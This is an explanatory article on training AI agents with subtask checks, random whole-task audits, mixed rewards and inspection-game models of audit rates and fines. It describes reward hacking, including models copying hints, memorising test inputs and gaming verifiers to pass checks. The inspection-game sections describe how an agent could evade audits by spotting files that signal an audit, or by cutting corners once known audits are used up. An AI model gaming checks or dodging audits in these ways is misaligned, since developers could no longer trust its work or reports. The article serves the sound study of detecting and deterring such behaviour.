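# Random whole-task grading and mixed rewards for agents trained on separate subtasks

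## How work can pass every part's check and fail as a whole

Random whole-task grading and mixed rewards are two methods for training AI agents on long tasks that developers have split into parts. An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and reads the results. Developers often train agents on each part separately and score the work with a subtask check, which tests that part alone and uses few resources. A whole-task grade judges whether the assembled work does what the user asked, and can use many times more.

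The subtask checks can give a different result from the whole-task grade, which takes more work to produce. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) sort every attempt into correct work, rejected work and accepted errors, which pass the check but fail the intended task. They also call accepted errors "hacks", as several other papers do, but the term covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate tricks. Correct work and accepted errors earn the same reward, and the paper proves that the training record alone is not enough to tell them apart. Random whole-task grading and mixed rewards both supply the missing information, though both have drawbacks.

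### How training changes the model

The training in question is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on the subject, describes it as a loop, which comes down to five steps:

1. The model produces a rollout, one complete attempt at the task. The software records the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that it wrote.
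2. A check turns the rollout into a number, the reward.
3. The algorithm sets a baseline, the reward to expect on this task. A reward of 0.7 could be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one.
4. Subtracting the baseline from the reward gives the advantage: how much better or worse than expected the rollout did.
5. The update makes the tokens of above-baseline rollouts more likely and those of below-baseline rollouts less likely. A limit, typically about 20% either way, stops one batch from moving any token's probability too far.

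The updated model then produces the next batch of rollouts.

Older methods train a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. For rollout *i* with reward *r*ᵢ,

advantage of *i* = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation,

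and in the basic version every token of the rollout gets that same advantage.

Take four rollouts that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Now suppose the fourth rollout is an accepted error, and a whole-task grade corrects its reward to 0. The mean drops to 0.25, the standard deviation to 0.43, and all four advantages change:

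| Rollout | Reward from the check | Advantage | Corrected reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2, rejected | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3, rejected | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4, accepted error | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |

Without the correction, the update reinforces the faulty and correct rollouts equally. The correction makes the faulty rollout less likely and increases the reinforcement of the correct one by almost three quarters, so a single grade affects rollouts that nobody graded.

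GRPO has one blind spot. If all four rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

### Why developers split long tasks

*ROSE* (2026) found that generating long rollouts took over 70% of training time. *PEARL* (2026) reports a share of 81.8% in an experiment on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs for agents to fix, even with four times as many processors generating rollouts as updating the model. GRPO adds waiting time because it cannot compute a baseline until the whole group has finished. *Pacemaker* (2026) gives an example with groups of eight in which one slow rollout delayed the finished ones by a factor of 3.2.

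Rewarding only the finished task also makes the signal per step sparser and noisier as tasks lengthen, as the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) observes. The problem can be severe early in training. Suppose a task has four independent parts and the model succeeds at each 40% of the time. It completes all four in about 2.6% of attempts, so roughly 81% of groups of eight attempts contain no success and produce no update. If the developer instead trains each part on its own check, all eight attempts get the same result in fewer than 2% of groups.

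Even when a final reward arrives, it is hard to use. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment (deciding how much each step contributed to a result), reports that agent runs typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns. If a run fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, plain GRPO penalises the dozens of sound actions after it just as heavily. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing a run's reward among its subtasks before the update. Training the parts separately goes further by giving each part its own short rollouts.

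An older argument for splitting tasks comes from Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit. Ought favoured supervising a task's steps over its final results, partly because final results are often unavailable and partly because a capable system will learn to game them. It conceded that end-to-end training nearly always does better on any single metric. Its argument also requires the short tasks to be meaningful independently of one another, which they often are not in software.

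### What goes wrong between the parts

The simplest failures are mismatched formats. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lookup function that returns a list while the code calling it expects a dictionary. The two pieces merge without conflict but do not work together. *EngiWorld* (2026), which tests agents on professional engineering software, documents similar problems in jobs that span several programs, including mismatched column names and scale errors on import.

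Agents also interfere with each other's work. In *CooperBench* (2026), a test of cooperation between coding agents, the agents duplicated work despite warnings and overwrote changes they expected to merge cleanly.

Assumptions that no check covers are harder to catch. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a service that stores prices in a database. One worker speeds it up by keeping recently read prices in a cache, and makes the existing update function clear the cached price whenever a price changes. Another worker, who has not seen this change, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. Each change is correct alone, but together they can make the service return an old price. If a customer looks up an item at 100 and a bulk update then cuts the price to 80, the next lookup still returns 100. The first worker's change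 introduced the rule that every price change must clear the cache, so the second worker had no reason to test for it.

How often this happens depends heavily on how closely the parts interact. Mediratta and colleagues gave pairs of requests either to one agent or to two agents unaware of each other, all running Claude Opus 4.8. When the requests had to share an interface, joint success fell from 86% with one agent to 57% with two. When they required conflicting edits to the same code, it fell from 62% to 16%, although each agent generally passed its own tests. But the benchmark includes only pairs that interact, and its two agents work for developers who never coordinated, which is a harsher setting than a planned split. Xia and colleagues measured two very different failure rates, neither of which is a rate for ordinary split work. On tasks built to contain an interface change, combining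 the patches caused new failures in 97% of runs. On pairs of changes from the reviewed history of a real project, it did so in 1 run of 834, perhaps because development and review had already made those changes compatible.

The size of the program also matters. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming jobs with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores, taken at its 90th percentile, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation, but the paper's explanation is plausible, which is that the number of internal interfaces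 grows much faster than the number of feature tests. The most relevant failures here are features that worked alone but failed to share state. Other failures were outright cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

### An invented example: moving a shop's order system

Consider an invented case, with invented numbers. A shop wants to move its order system to a new database, and a developer trains agents to do the job in four parts:

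- the schema, meaning the tables and the rules that link them; the check is that it loads without errors
- the data import; the check is that the row count matches the old system
- the interface through which the website reads and writes orders; the check is that it returns a test order correctly
- the monthly sales report; the check is that it adds up a small sample file correctly

Suppose the import stores prices in cents and the report reads them as dollars. The shop's reported revenue is then a hundred times too high, but all four checks pass, because the import check only counts rows and the report check uses its own sample file. Or suppose the import and the interface both convert order times to a standard time zone. The times are then shifted twice, and orders from the last evening of a month can appear in the next month.

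Each part passes its check in 95 of 100 attempts, independently of the others, so all four pass in 0.95⁴, or about 81 of 100. The finished system works in 60. If a working system always passes the four checks, then 100 attempts divide into 60 correct ones, about 21 accepted errors and about 19 rejections. The accepted errors are 26% of the attempts that pass everything. (Independence is a simplification. One misread instruction can sink several parts at once, and failures that cluster like this would lift the all-pass rate above 81.)

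More training on the same checks may not help. Suppose it raises each part's pass rate to 99%, but 26% of the systems that pass every check are still faulty. Then 96 of every 100 attempts pass every check, and the number of faulty systems accepted rises from 21 to 25.

Whole-task grading replays a year of real orders through the new system and compares every monthly report with the old system's. This takes 40 times the resources of the four subtask checks combined. If those checks take 1 unit per attempt, adding the whole-task grade raises the total to 41. Grading only a random tenth of attempts brings the average to 5 units.

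### What grading a whole software task involves

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 20 large jobs, such as rewriting the server-management system Kubernetes in another programming language. Each is estimated to take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, and agents get 2 to 10 hours per attempt. Attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens, and a single long one can cost hundreds of dollars. At $200 per attempt, a GRPO group of eight would cost $1,600 before grading.

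The grading is elaborate, with about 3,600 tests for the Kubernetes job alone. The published details include run limits and costs but no grading times, so they don't directly support the factor of 40 in the shop example.

For several jobs that end in a product people use, grading has two stages. Fixed tests first check the parts users don't see, such as data storage and security. Then an AI agent opens the application in a browser and tries to do what a user would do, and a separate judge scores the evidence it collects. The reward is the lower of the two stages' scores. One attempt at a Slack-style chat program passed the fixed tests, but the browsing agent found that users couldn't get past the registration box. If the stages score 1 and 0, the minimum gives no reward, whereas an average would still give half. The rule works because both stages count on every attempt, but a developer with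 a training budget wants to avoid that expense.

The agents' own tests were a poor substitute for the official ones. One agent extending an interpreter counted 34,212 passed tests and no failures, then submitted work that failed the stricter official suite. Desai and colleagues found some gap between the agent's testing and the official tests in 524 of the 526 failures they analysed. They did not test the newest models, so the failure rate may have changed.

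### Two remedies and four choices

The first remedy is to audit some attempts by grading the whole task. In the simplest version, each attempt has the same audit probability *p*, and failing an audit reduces the attempt's reward by a fine *F*. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tests budgeted audits of this general kind inside GRPO. The other remedy is to mix rewards by adding an outcome reward for the finished task to the process rewards for its parts. Training systems differ in how they combine these rewards. A developer can use both remedies by computing the outcome reward on a random sample of attempts.

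Either way, the developer has to decide how often to grade the whole task. In the shop example, grading one attempt in ten this way would catch about 2 of the 21 accepted errors in every 100 attempts.

The deduction has to be large enough to make up for the errors that go unaudited. If the chance of an audit is *p*, the deduction is *F*, and an audit always detects the failure, the expected deduction is *p* times *F*. With a reward of 1 for passing all the checks and *p* at one tenth, a deduction of 10 lowers the average reward for an accepted error to 0, the same as for rejected work.

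Large, rare penalties make training noisier. With those numbers, the same faulty system gets a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and −9 the tenth time. In GRPO, that −9 also shifts the baseline for every other rollout in its group.

A failing grade for the whole task does not identify which parts caused the failure. When the revenue figure comes out a hundred times too high, the fault lies between the import and the report, and changing either one would fix it. Penalizing all four parts also punishes the schema and the interface, which were fine. A single broken part can also block the checks on others. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) had teams of agents build software from scratch. One broken prerequisite, such as a login that did not work, made as many as 14 later checks impossible to run, and such cascades appeared in 39% of runs. The agents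 responsible for the later features lost credit for work that may have been correct.

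## What part-level checks cannot reveal, and what auditing a quarter of the work adds

Training agents on checks of individual parts can make the finished work worse while the reward goes up. Moya and colleagues worked out when this happens, why it doesn't appear in the training record, and how auditing a sample of the work can reverse it.

Let *g* be the probability that an attempt is correct and *h* the probability that it is wrong but accepted. The checks accept an attempt with probability *a* = *g* + *h*, and errors make up a share *q* = *h*/*a* of the accepted work. In the shop example, *g* is 0.60 and *h* is 0.21, so *a* is 0.81 and *q* is 0.26. The remaining 0.19 is rejected work. The average reward is *a*, regardless of *q*.

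### When reward rises while correctness falls

Correct work is the accepted work minus the errors, or *g* = *a*(1 − *q*). Its rate of change is therefore

change in *g* = (1 − *q*) × change in *a* − *a* × change in *q*.

Correctness can fall even as acceptance rises, if the share of accepted systems with errors grows enough. Suppose training raises the shop's acceptance rate from 81% to 90%. If the error share stays at 26%, the number of working systems rises from 60 to about 67 in 100. If the error share grows to 40%, the number falls to 54. At an error share of one third, it stays at 60.

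Whether the share grows depends on how the model's parameters link the three groups. For each group, some small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of its probability fastest. Call these directions C for correct work, E for accepted errors and R for rejected work. Under exact updates, the error share grows when

(E − C)·(C − R) + *q*|E − C|² > 0.

The first term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", measures whether the change that favours correct work over rejected work also favours accepted errors over correct work. It can be positive or negative. The second term, "hack bias", is never negative. Accepted errors earn reward, so the update leans toward them in proportion to their share.

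To picture leakage, suppose the shop's imports lie on a scale and differ only in how much of the old data they leave unchanged. Rejected imports rewrite rows and lose some (position 0), correct ones keep every row but convert the prices (position 1), and faulty ones copy everything unchanged, including prices in cents (position 2). Training moves the model up the scale, away from the rejected imports, which favours the faulty imports most. Leakage is 1 and hack bias is 0.26, so the error share grows. If the faulty imports were at 0.5, leakage would be −0.5 and hack bias only 0.065, so the error share would shrink.

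Moya and colleagues tested the formula in contextual bandits, one-step problems in which the model picks a response from a fixed list. Acceptance started at two thirds in every run. With a starting error share of 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout. The two forces balanced at a starting share of 25%. The outcome also depended on the features of the *rejected* responses. Starting from 30%, the researchers could bring the decline forward or prevent it by changing only those features.

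The share *q* pools all tasks, so it can rise even if the mix of correct and faulty answers within each task stays fixed. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show in *Wrong the Same Way* that it can rise by almost 6 percentage points this way, when acceptance rises most on tasks where errors were already common.

Li and colleagues also found that training can suppress errors that the checker accepts. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, GRPO cut the average error share by about 10 percentage points, from about 13%. When it was the same for all 64, the share rose by 66 points. When the checker rejects an answer on one problem, training lowers that answer's probability, and because the problems share parameters, its probability falls on the others too. By this account,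 unconverted prices are more dangerous than a fault found in only one shop, because they could pass the checks in many migration jobs.

Errors that a real test suite accepts can persist during training without becoming more common or doing much harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on a public suite with about three tests per task and compared them with models trained on about a hundred extra tests per task. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow over 400 steps, or in runs of 800. In the main model, the weaker suite inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but performance on new tasks differed by only 0.2 points.

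### What the training record leaves out

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what a developer can learn from the record about which case applies, even if the record includes every prompt, response, check result and parameter update.

The record cannot establish that accepted errors exist. Two versions of the shop's training run could have the same starting model, checks and random numbers, but in one every system that passes the four checks works, and in the other 26% of them are faulty. The first batch is identical in both, so the rewards, the update and the next batch are too, and the records match at every step. An alarm based on the record therefore goes off in both versions or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

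Knowing that some accepted systems are faulty is not enough to tell which ones. If a labelling of the accepted systems includes both correct and faulty ones, swapping the two labels throughout gives another labelling that also contains errors and produces the same record. Any verdict on a particular system is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so the chance of a mistake is at least one half under at least one of them.

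The same swap shows that no rule based on the record alone is guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct work. An update that makes faulty systems rarer in one version makes working systems rarer in the other. This includes the common penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which limits how much the model changes but does not favour correct work.

These are worst-case results, and the swapped version is often absurd. In the shop, it would count a revenue figure a hundred times too high as correct. An engineer who reads the import code can rule that out, and so might a capable AI monitor, because both know something about the task that the checks do not test. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical case in which models that had to infer a logical rule instead listed each example's label, which satisfied the checker.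 This shortcut fails on logically equivalent versions of the task, and training with a second checker that required answers to hold up on those versions eliminated it. The shop could similarly compare the year's total revenue with the old system's. This simple check would catch the cents error, but not orders assigned to the wrong month.

Audits give the developer outside information without requiring them to guess the fault in advance. Each audit rules out every labelling that disagrees with its result.

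### How projected audit correction works

Moya and colleagues use the audits to change the update itself:

1. The model produces a batch of attempts, and the cheap checks accept or reject each one.
2. The software estimates the acceptance direction, the change to the parameters that raises acceptance fastest.
3. It selects accepted attempts at random, each with audit probability *p*, and grades them in full.
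4. From the errors it finds, it estimates the error direction, the change that makes accepted errors more likely fastest. Each error counts 1/*p* times to make up for the unaudited ones, a method called inverse-probability weighting.
5. It removes the part of the error direction that lies along the acceptance direction. This is the projection.
6. It multiplies the remainder by a strength λ and subtracts it from the ordinary update.

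The projection is there because correct and faulty systems both load without errors and return the test order, so a push against faulty systems can also make correct ones rarer. After the projection, the correction no longer slows the growth of acceptance, provided the step is small enough. Accepted work is either correct or faulty, so any probability the correction takes from accepted faulty work goes to correct work.

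For example, an invented model has two parameters. Raising the first makes correct work and errors each 2 units more likely. Raising the second makes errors 1 unit more likely and correct work 1 unit less likely. The acceptance direction is then (4, 0), and the error direction is (2, 1). Removing the part of the error direction that lies along the acceptance direction leaves (0, 1).

| Update | Direction | Correct work | Accepted errors | Acceptance |
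|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap reward only | (4, 0) | +8 | +8 | +16 |
| Unprojected correction, λ = 3 | (−2, −3) | −1 | −7 | −8 |
| Projected correction, λ = 5 | (4, −5) | +13 | +3 | +16 |
| Projected correction, λ = 10 | (4, −10) | +18 | −2 | +16 |

In the last two rows, the part-level reward pushes errors up by 8, so a correction of 5 only slows their growth, while a correction of 10 reverses it. To reduce errors, the correction must be larger than the push from the part-level reward and stay larger as the model changes.

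If it does, the paper gives a bound on the error share after training time *t*:

*q*(*t*) ≤ e^(−λκ*t*) *q*(0) + (*D*/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκ*t*)).

Here *D* is an upper bound on the pressure toward errors, and κ is a lower bound on how much useful direction the audits supply relative to the error share. The effect of the starting error share fades, but continuing pressure can leave an error share of up to *D*/4λκ. The proof assumes that audits cover every error the model might make. Random audits give the right direction on average, but the estimate from a single batch can point the wrong way.

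The projection is also weak when the model almost never produces a working system, which matters for long tasks. Nearly all accepted work is then faulty, so the acceptance and error directions are nearly the same, and removing one from the other leaves little to correct with.

### The digit-replacement experiment

To test the method on a language model, Moya and colleagues gave Qwen2-0.5B, a small open-weight model, a simple task. Each prompt contains six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, the input 121122 becomes 122112122121. A correct answer has all twelve digits right, but the partial check covers only the last two. Each prompt also includes a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so a model that copies the hint gives a wrong answer that passes the check.

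The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct examples, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected examples. The resulting model answered correctly 30.5% of the time and made accepted errors 39.1% of the time. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, each with two prompts and eight responses per prompt, and repeated every condition five times.

| Training | Audit probability | Correct | Accepted errors |
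|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | 1 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With projected correction | 0.5 | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| With projected correction | 0.25 | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| With unprojected correction | 1 | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With unprojected correction | 0.5 | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| With unprojected correction | 0.25 | 96.1% | 3.4% |

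GRPO alone raised acceptance to 99.4% but nearly eliminated correct answers. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses prevented this with an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. The difference between 97.2% and 95.2% is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and so is the margin by which auditing a quarter unexpectedly did better than auditing half.

The projection made little difference by the end, but it helped earlier. With full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85% with the projection and 66% without it, measured on only 32 responses per run.

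So few audits were enough partly because the software rescales every correction to be at least as long as the ordinary training step. Fewer audits therefore make the correction's direction less accurate but do not weaken it, and the 1/*p* weighting cancels out. The correction disappears only when the audits in a batch find no errors. With a quarter audited, that would happen in about 19% of batches of 16 at the starting error rate and about 42% at the shop's 21% error rate.

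The saving could still be large. Checking would take about 33 units per attempt on average if every accepted system in the shop were audited, and about 9 if a quarter were. Neither figure includes generating the attempts, which partial auditing does not reduce.

Auditing a quarter of the work is not always enough, though. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, random audits checked a third of single passes and deducted a penalty for each error found, yet the rate of accepted errors late in training was still 46–56%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an arithmetic experiment in which a trusted grader had to replace the faulty one every second step to prevent collapse. Even then, the model kept producing the phrase that had fooled the faulty grader. The digit task was more favourable because the model started with plenty of correct answers and because copying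 a hint is very different from working out the answer.

### From single answers to assembled work

The theory assumes a fixed check that never rejects correct work, but real checks often do. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers reject 7–14% of correct mathematics answers on average, and 42–65% on general science questions. In the shop, the row-count check would reject an import that rightly removed duplicate orders. Audits of accepted work never find such cases. Total correctness can fall if correct work that the check rejects decreases faster than correct work that it accepts increases.

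The audits also have to be accurate. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that failed the extra tests, and confirmed only 48% as wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. If those tests were used as the audit, about half of the errors used in the correction would be unconfirmed.

Moya and colleagues study single responses, so applying their results to split tasks is an inference. The three limits carry over easily. If each part's reward comes only from its own check, the training records are the same whether or not the assembled system works, so the argument from identical records still holds.

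The correction is harder to transfer because a failed audit does not show which parts to penalize, and the simplest version would penalize all of them. The harm to sound parts might average out over many audits, but it could be considerable with only a few resource-intensive audits per batch. Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, found no training studies of verification for agents, so there was little direct evidence on how large that harm would be.

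## Inspection games: how often to check and how much to punish

A developer who penalizes agents for failed audits has to choose the audit rate and the size of the penalty together. Economists and game theorists have studied this trade-off since the 1960s, for crime, tax evasion and arms control, and their formulas are a useful starting point.

### The deterrence condition

Let *g* be the extra reward that a shortcut earns over careful work. In the shop example, suppose an import that converts every price passes the row-count check 90% of the time, because the conversion sometimes drops a row. An import that copies the prices unchanged always passes. If the reward for passing is 1, *g* is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

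With audit probability *p*, fine *F* and a chance *d* that an audit detects the fault, the shortcut does not pay when

*p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *g*.

At equality the shortcut and careful work earn the same, so in practice the fine should be a little higher. The table below gives the required audit rates for *g* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.9. Its last column uses the shop's resource figures of 1 unit for the subtask checks and 40 for a whole-task grade.

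| Fine *F* | Audit rate needed | Average checking per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 9.9 units |
| 1 | 11% | 5.4 units |
| 5 | 2.2% | 1.9 units |
| 50 | 0.22% | 1.1 units |

A fine below 0.11 never deters this shortcut, even if the developer audits everything.

The gain *g* depends on how well the model does the honest job. If careful imports passed only 30% of the time, *g* would be 0.7, and deterring shortcuts with a fine of 1 would require an audit rate of 78%. Shortcuts are therefore hardest to deter early in training, when careful work often fails.

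Honest mistakes and faulty audits weaken deterrence further. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, give a version of the condition that covers both. Let ε be the chance that an attempt turns out the opposite of what the agent was aiming for, so that careful work comes out wrong or a shortcut happens to work. Let *f* be the chance that an audit fails sound work. Careful work now pays some fines too, and only the difference deters:

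*p* × (1 − 2ε) × (*d* − *f*) × *F* ≥ *g*.

With ε = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1, a fine of 1 needs an audit rate of 21%, almost double the earlier figure. Long tasks offer many chances for an honest mistake, so their ε could be large. As ε approaches one half, careful agents are fined nearly as often as careless ones, and no fine of practical size deters carelessness.

### Why neither side settles on a fixed action

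The deterrence condition assumes a fixed audit rate. In an inspection game, an inspector chooses whether to audit by weighing the cost of auditing against the harm from a missed fault. Suppose an undetected fault costs the shop 1,000 units, an audit costs 40, and the fine is 1. Each cell below gives the agent's average gain compared with careful work, followed by the inspector's average loss.

| | No audit | Audit |
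|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 0; 0 | 0; 40 |
| Shortcut | +0.1; 1,000 | −0.8; 140 |

(The 140 is the audit itself plus a one-in-ten chance of missing the fault.)

No cell is stable. If the agent always works carefully, the inspector saves 40 units by not auditing. Without audits, the agent does better by taking the shortcut. Once the agent takes it, the inspector does better by auditing, and then the agent does better by working carefully again.

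The only equilibrium is one in which both sides randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by switching:

- The agent is indifferent when the expected fine equals the gain, or *p* × 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. The inspector audits 11% of the time.
- The inspector is indifferent when an audit saves as much as it costs. It saves 900 units if the work is faulty, so if *q* is the rate of shortcuts, *q* × 900 = 40. The agent takes the shortcut 4.4% of the time.

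How often the agent takes shortcuts depends only on the inspector's costs. If the fine rises from 1 to 5, the inspector audits 2.2% of the time instead of 11%, and the agent takes as many shortcuts as before. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this point around 1990, and it is now known as the paradox of penalties. In the laboratory experiments with people that Agarwal and colleagues cite, heavier punishment did lead to fewer inspections, but offenders responded to it more than the equilibrium predicts.

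### Committing to an audit rate in advance

The paradox disappears if the inspector can commit to an audit rate. If the inspector announces a rate just above 11% and lets a random device decide whether to audit each attempt, the agent's best response is to work carefully every time. The inspector then loses only about 4.4 units per attempt, all from auditing, compared with 44.4 in the game without commitment. The agent earns the same with or without commitment. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), which extends work by Michael Maschler, proves that committing to the equilibrium rate improves the inspector's result whenever the inspector prefers compliance at that rate.

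Commitment also makes larger fines useful. With a fine of 5, the committed inspector needs an audit rate of only 2.2% and loses 0.9 units per attempt, while the inspector who decides case by case still loses 44.4.

A developer who trains an agent can easily commit to an audit rate by setting it in the training software, which keeps auditing at that rate even when every recent audit has passed. But the developer can still change the setting, and lowering it to save resources is tempting after a long run of clean audits. If the rate falls below the threshold, training starts to favour the shortcut again.

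The rate can be public, but the agent must not know which attempts the software will audit. *Blindfold* (2026), a paper about keeping the random draw secret from AI agents, credits Gans and Holden (2026) with the general result that random oversight deters a reward-maximising agent only if the agent cannot learn the outcome of the draw before it acts. The simplest safeguard is to make the draw after the attempt has finished. A draw made earlier can leak through the set-up of the task. For example, if the shop's software loads a year of old orders before the agent starts, but only for attempts it will audit, the agent can check for those files and work carefully only when they are there.

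### Becker's case for rare, heavy fines

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated an offence as a choice in which a person weighs the gain against the probability and severity of punishment. Catching offenders uses police and courts, but a fine mostly transfers money. If offenders respond only to the expected fine, halving the detection rate and doubling the fine saves resources and deters just as well. Repeating this step leads toward almost no detection and enormous fines.

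Taken literally, the argument always favors checking less often and punishing more. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds the same problem with payments to an AI agent. If inspection can be random, there may be no best contract, because the principal can always inspect a little less often and increase the payments. Becker himself thought that real offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment.

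Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (1979) extended the analysis to people who dislike risk. Consider a driver with savings of 100 whose satisfaction grows with the square root of her wealth. A certain fine of 10 leaves her with 90. A one-in-nine chance of a fine of 90 costs the same on average, but she would find it as bad as losing 14.6 for certain, so it deters her more. But drivers who still break the rule bear a burden of 14.6 while the state collects only 10 on average, and the difference benefits no one. They found that the best policy can therefore combine moderate fines with frequent checks, and can even mean checking everyone if detection is cheap enough. A model in training has no savings, but large, rare fines still do harm by adding noise to its training.

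Fines also have practical limits, since nobody can pay more than they own. A cap on the fine sets a minimum audit rate. If the largest workable fine in the shop is 5, the audit rate cannot go below 2.2%.

Wrongful punishment is another reason to keep fines moderate. If audits wrongly fail 10% of sound work, a fine of 1 at an 11% audit rate falls on about 110 of every 10,000 sound attempts. A fine of 50 at a 0.22% audit rate falls on about 2. The average wrongful fine per sound attempt is the same, but in training the larger fines could strongly discourage whatever those two attempts did well. Zhang's check of the failed programs suggests that such mistakes may be common in practice.

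*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a setting where threatening harsher punishment also hurts the inspector. The example is a hospital that audits whether employees look at patient records without good reason. The hospital chooses how to spread its audits and how severe the punishment will be, and the employee then picks the most attractive violation. Severity has an upper limit, and raising it lowers the hospital's payoff proportionally, whether or not the hospital catches anyone, because a fearful workplace is less productive.

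Consider a simplified version with a single shortcut, where each unit of fine costs the shop 1 unit of resources and an audit costs 40. The cheapest combination that deters the shortcut is a fine of 2.1 with an audit rate of 5.3%. If each unit of fine costs 4 units instead, the cheapest combination has half the fine, about 1.05, and twice the audit rate, 10.5%.

Blocki and colleagues also proved that, apart from edge cases, the best way to divide audits among targets gives each target either no audits or just enough to make it exactly as tempting as the one the employee chooses. Suppose looking at a celebrity's record is worth 0.6 to an employee and looking at an ordinary record is worth 0.2, the fine is 1, and the hospital can audit only one of the two. If it audits the celebrity's record 70% of the time and the ordinary record 30%, the employee can expect to lose 0.1 by looking at either.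 With a fine of 0.5, the best split is 90–10, and the employee can still expect to gain 0.15 from either record. If the fine is below 0.8, no split deters both violations.

### Spreading a fixed number of audits over time

A long task may involve several audits, and an agent that can count them may notice when they run out. Von Stengel's game models this situation. An inspector has *m* inspections to spread over *n* periods, and the inspectee sees each inspection as it happens. An undetected violation earns the inspectee a reward. A violation during an inspection ends the game and brings a penalty of *b* times that reward.

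In equilibrium, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability

*p* = *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) ÷ *s*(*n*, *m*),

where *s*(*n*, *m*) is the sum, for *i* from 0 to *m*, of the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*, times *b* to the power *m* − *i*. The inspector then applies the same formula to the periods and inspections that remain. Take ten periods, two inspections and an inspectee who plans a single violation worth 1:

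| Penalty factor *b* | Chance of inspection in period 1 | Inspectee's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 8% | 0.15 |

If the only penalty is that the game ends, the inspector is equally likely to inspect any pair of periods. With a heavier penalty, the inspector saves inspections for later, because an unused inspection remains a threat in every later period. If there is only one inspection, the inspector is 1 + *b* times as likely to use it in the last period as in any other.

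The formula does not depend on how many violations the inspectee has already got away with. This is useful because an inspector usually doesn't know what happened in periods without an inspection. But von Stengel shows that the formula is independent of past violations only if the penalty for each violation is a fixed multiple of its reward.

Commitment also helps here. Suppose the penalty factor is 1 and a detected violation is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one. Committing to the same schedule lowers the inspector's expected loss from 0.89 to 0.64, because the inspectee complies while any inspections remain. After the last inspection, the inspectee violates as often as planned.

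An agent that moves the shop's orders in ten stages, and can see each time the software replays the old orders, would be in a similar position. After the second of two replays, it could take shortcuts in all the remaining stages. Deciding at random at each stage whether to audit avoids this, but then the developer can't fix the number of audits in advance. The same problem doesn't arise across separate training attempts, because the agent doesn't remember earlier ones. But if the developer uses up the whole grading budget early in training, later updates will have no audits.

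### When the auditor is also in training

So far the inspector has been a person or a fixed program. If the inspector is also a model that learns from rewards, its incentives matter as much as the agent's. Becker and George Stigler raised the same issue for police and judges in 1974, and suggested paying enforcers enough to make collusion with offenders unattractive.

Agarwal and colleagues study a solver, which produces answers, and an auditor, which decides whether to challenge them. The solver gains Ω from a persuasive wrong answer and loses *F* if the auditor challenges it. The auditor earns *c* for catching a wrong answer, pays *k* for each audit, and pays a further *w* for challenging a right one. In the equilibrium,

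compliance rate = (*c* − *k*) ÷ (*c* + *w*), and audit rate = Ω ÷ *F*.

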